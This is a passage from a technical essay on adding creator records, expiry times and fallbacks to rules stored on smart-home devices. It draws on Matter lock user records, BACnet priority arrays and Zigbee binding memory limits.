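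A home device could offer the same choice, with an offline limit for a remote unlocking rule and only an end date for a bedside lamp rule. BACnet schedules have a simpler fallback. Chipkin's *What the Schedule Object Is* explains that the controller uses a default value when no scheduled event is in effect.

### The fields a device-side rule would need

For a device to end a rule by itself and show where the rule came from, the stored rule would need a creator, a creation time, an expiry time and a fallback. Other kinds of entries already have similar fields.

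Matter locks come closest to recording a creator. A lock keeps a list of users, each with door codes or other credentials, and Home Assistant's *Get lock users* shows that a hub can read which controller created each user and which one last changed it. As with bindings, the lock identifies only the controller's fabric, not the person or agent. According to Matter.js' *DoorLock.GetUserResponse*, the creator field is empty if the lock can't determine the creator and changes to 0 if the creator's fabric is later deleted. If an owner disconnects a platform because it added unwanted entries, the lock therefore loses the record of which entries that platform made. The hub should copy these records before it removes a fabric.

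The device should record each rule's creator itself, based on the secure connection that carried the request. Otherwise a sender could choose a misleading name, as guests could with the Kwikset lock.

Google's developer reference for energy suggestions lists a creation time, start and expiry times, and a campaign ID that could show why the suggestion exists. A binding with the same fields would have a complete lease and most of the information needed for a tag.

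In BACnet, such information can outlast a command. An official interpretation from ASHRAE (2024), the engineering society that maintains the standard, quotes the rule that the source of a point's current value comes from the priority slot supplying it, or is "None" if all slots are empty. The current source may therefore no longer identify an agent after its command ends. But according to Elipse's *timeValue.commandTimeArray*, a separate list records when each priority level last received or gave up a command, so a technician could still see that level 10 became free at noon on 23 January.

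Memory is one obstacle for small devices. Adding an 8-byte address for the creator and two 4-byte times to a Zigbee binding for a single lamp would increase it from 21 bytes to 37, so the space for ten bindings would hold only five. Replacing the address with a one-byte number, like Matter's fabric index, would leave room for seven. The device would also have to save the new expiry time at every renewal, and flash memory wears out after many writes.

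Clocks are harder to add. A battery-powered button usually has no calendar, so it can't detect when 23 January arrives. It could count down the remaining time and save the count every few hours, so that a battery change would delay the end of the rule but not cancel it. Or it could request the time from the hub whenever someone pressed it. It would then need a fallback in case the hub didn't reply, and the right fallback would depend on whether the button controlled a lamp or a heater.

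Devices already in people's homes would benefit least. The Connectivity Standards Alliance normally publishes two minor versions of Matter a year, but manufacturers decide which optional features to add and whether to update older products. An old controller that rewrote a switch's binding list without recognizing the new fields might also delete the expiry times. For years, hubs would have to keep track of which devices could end a rule by themselves. A bedside button bought before such a change probably couldn't, so an agent that needed the button to control a heater for two weeks should build that rule in the hub.
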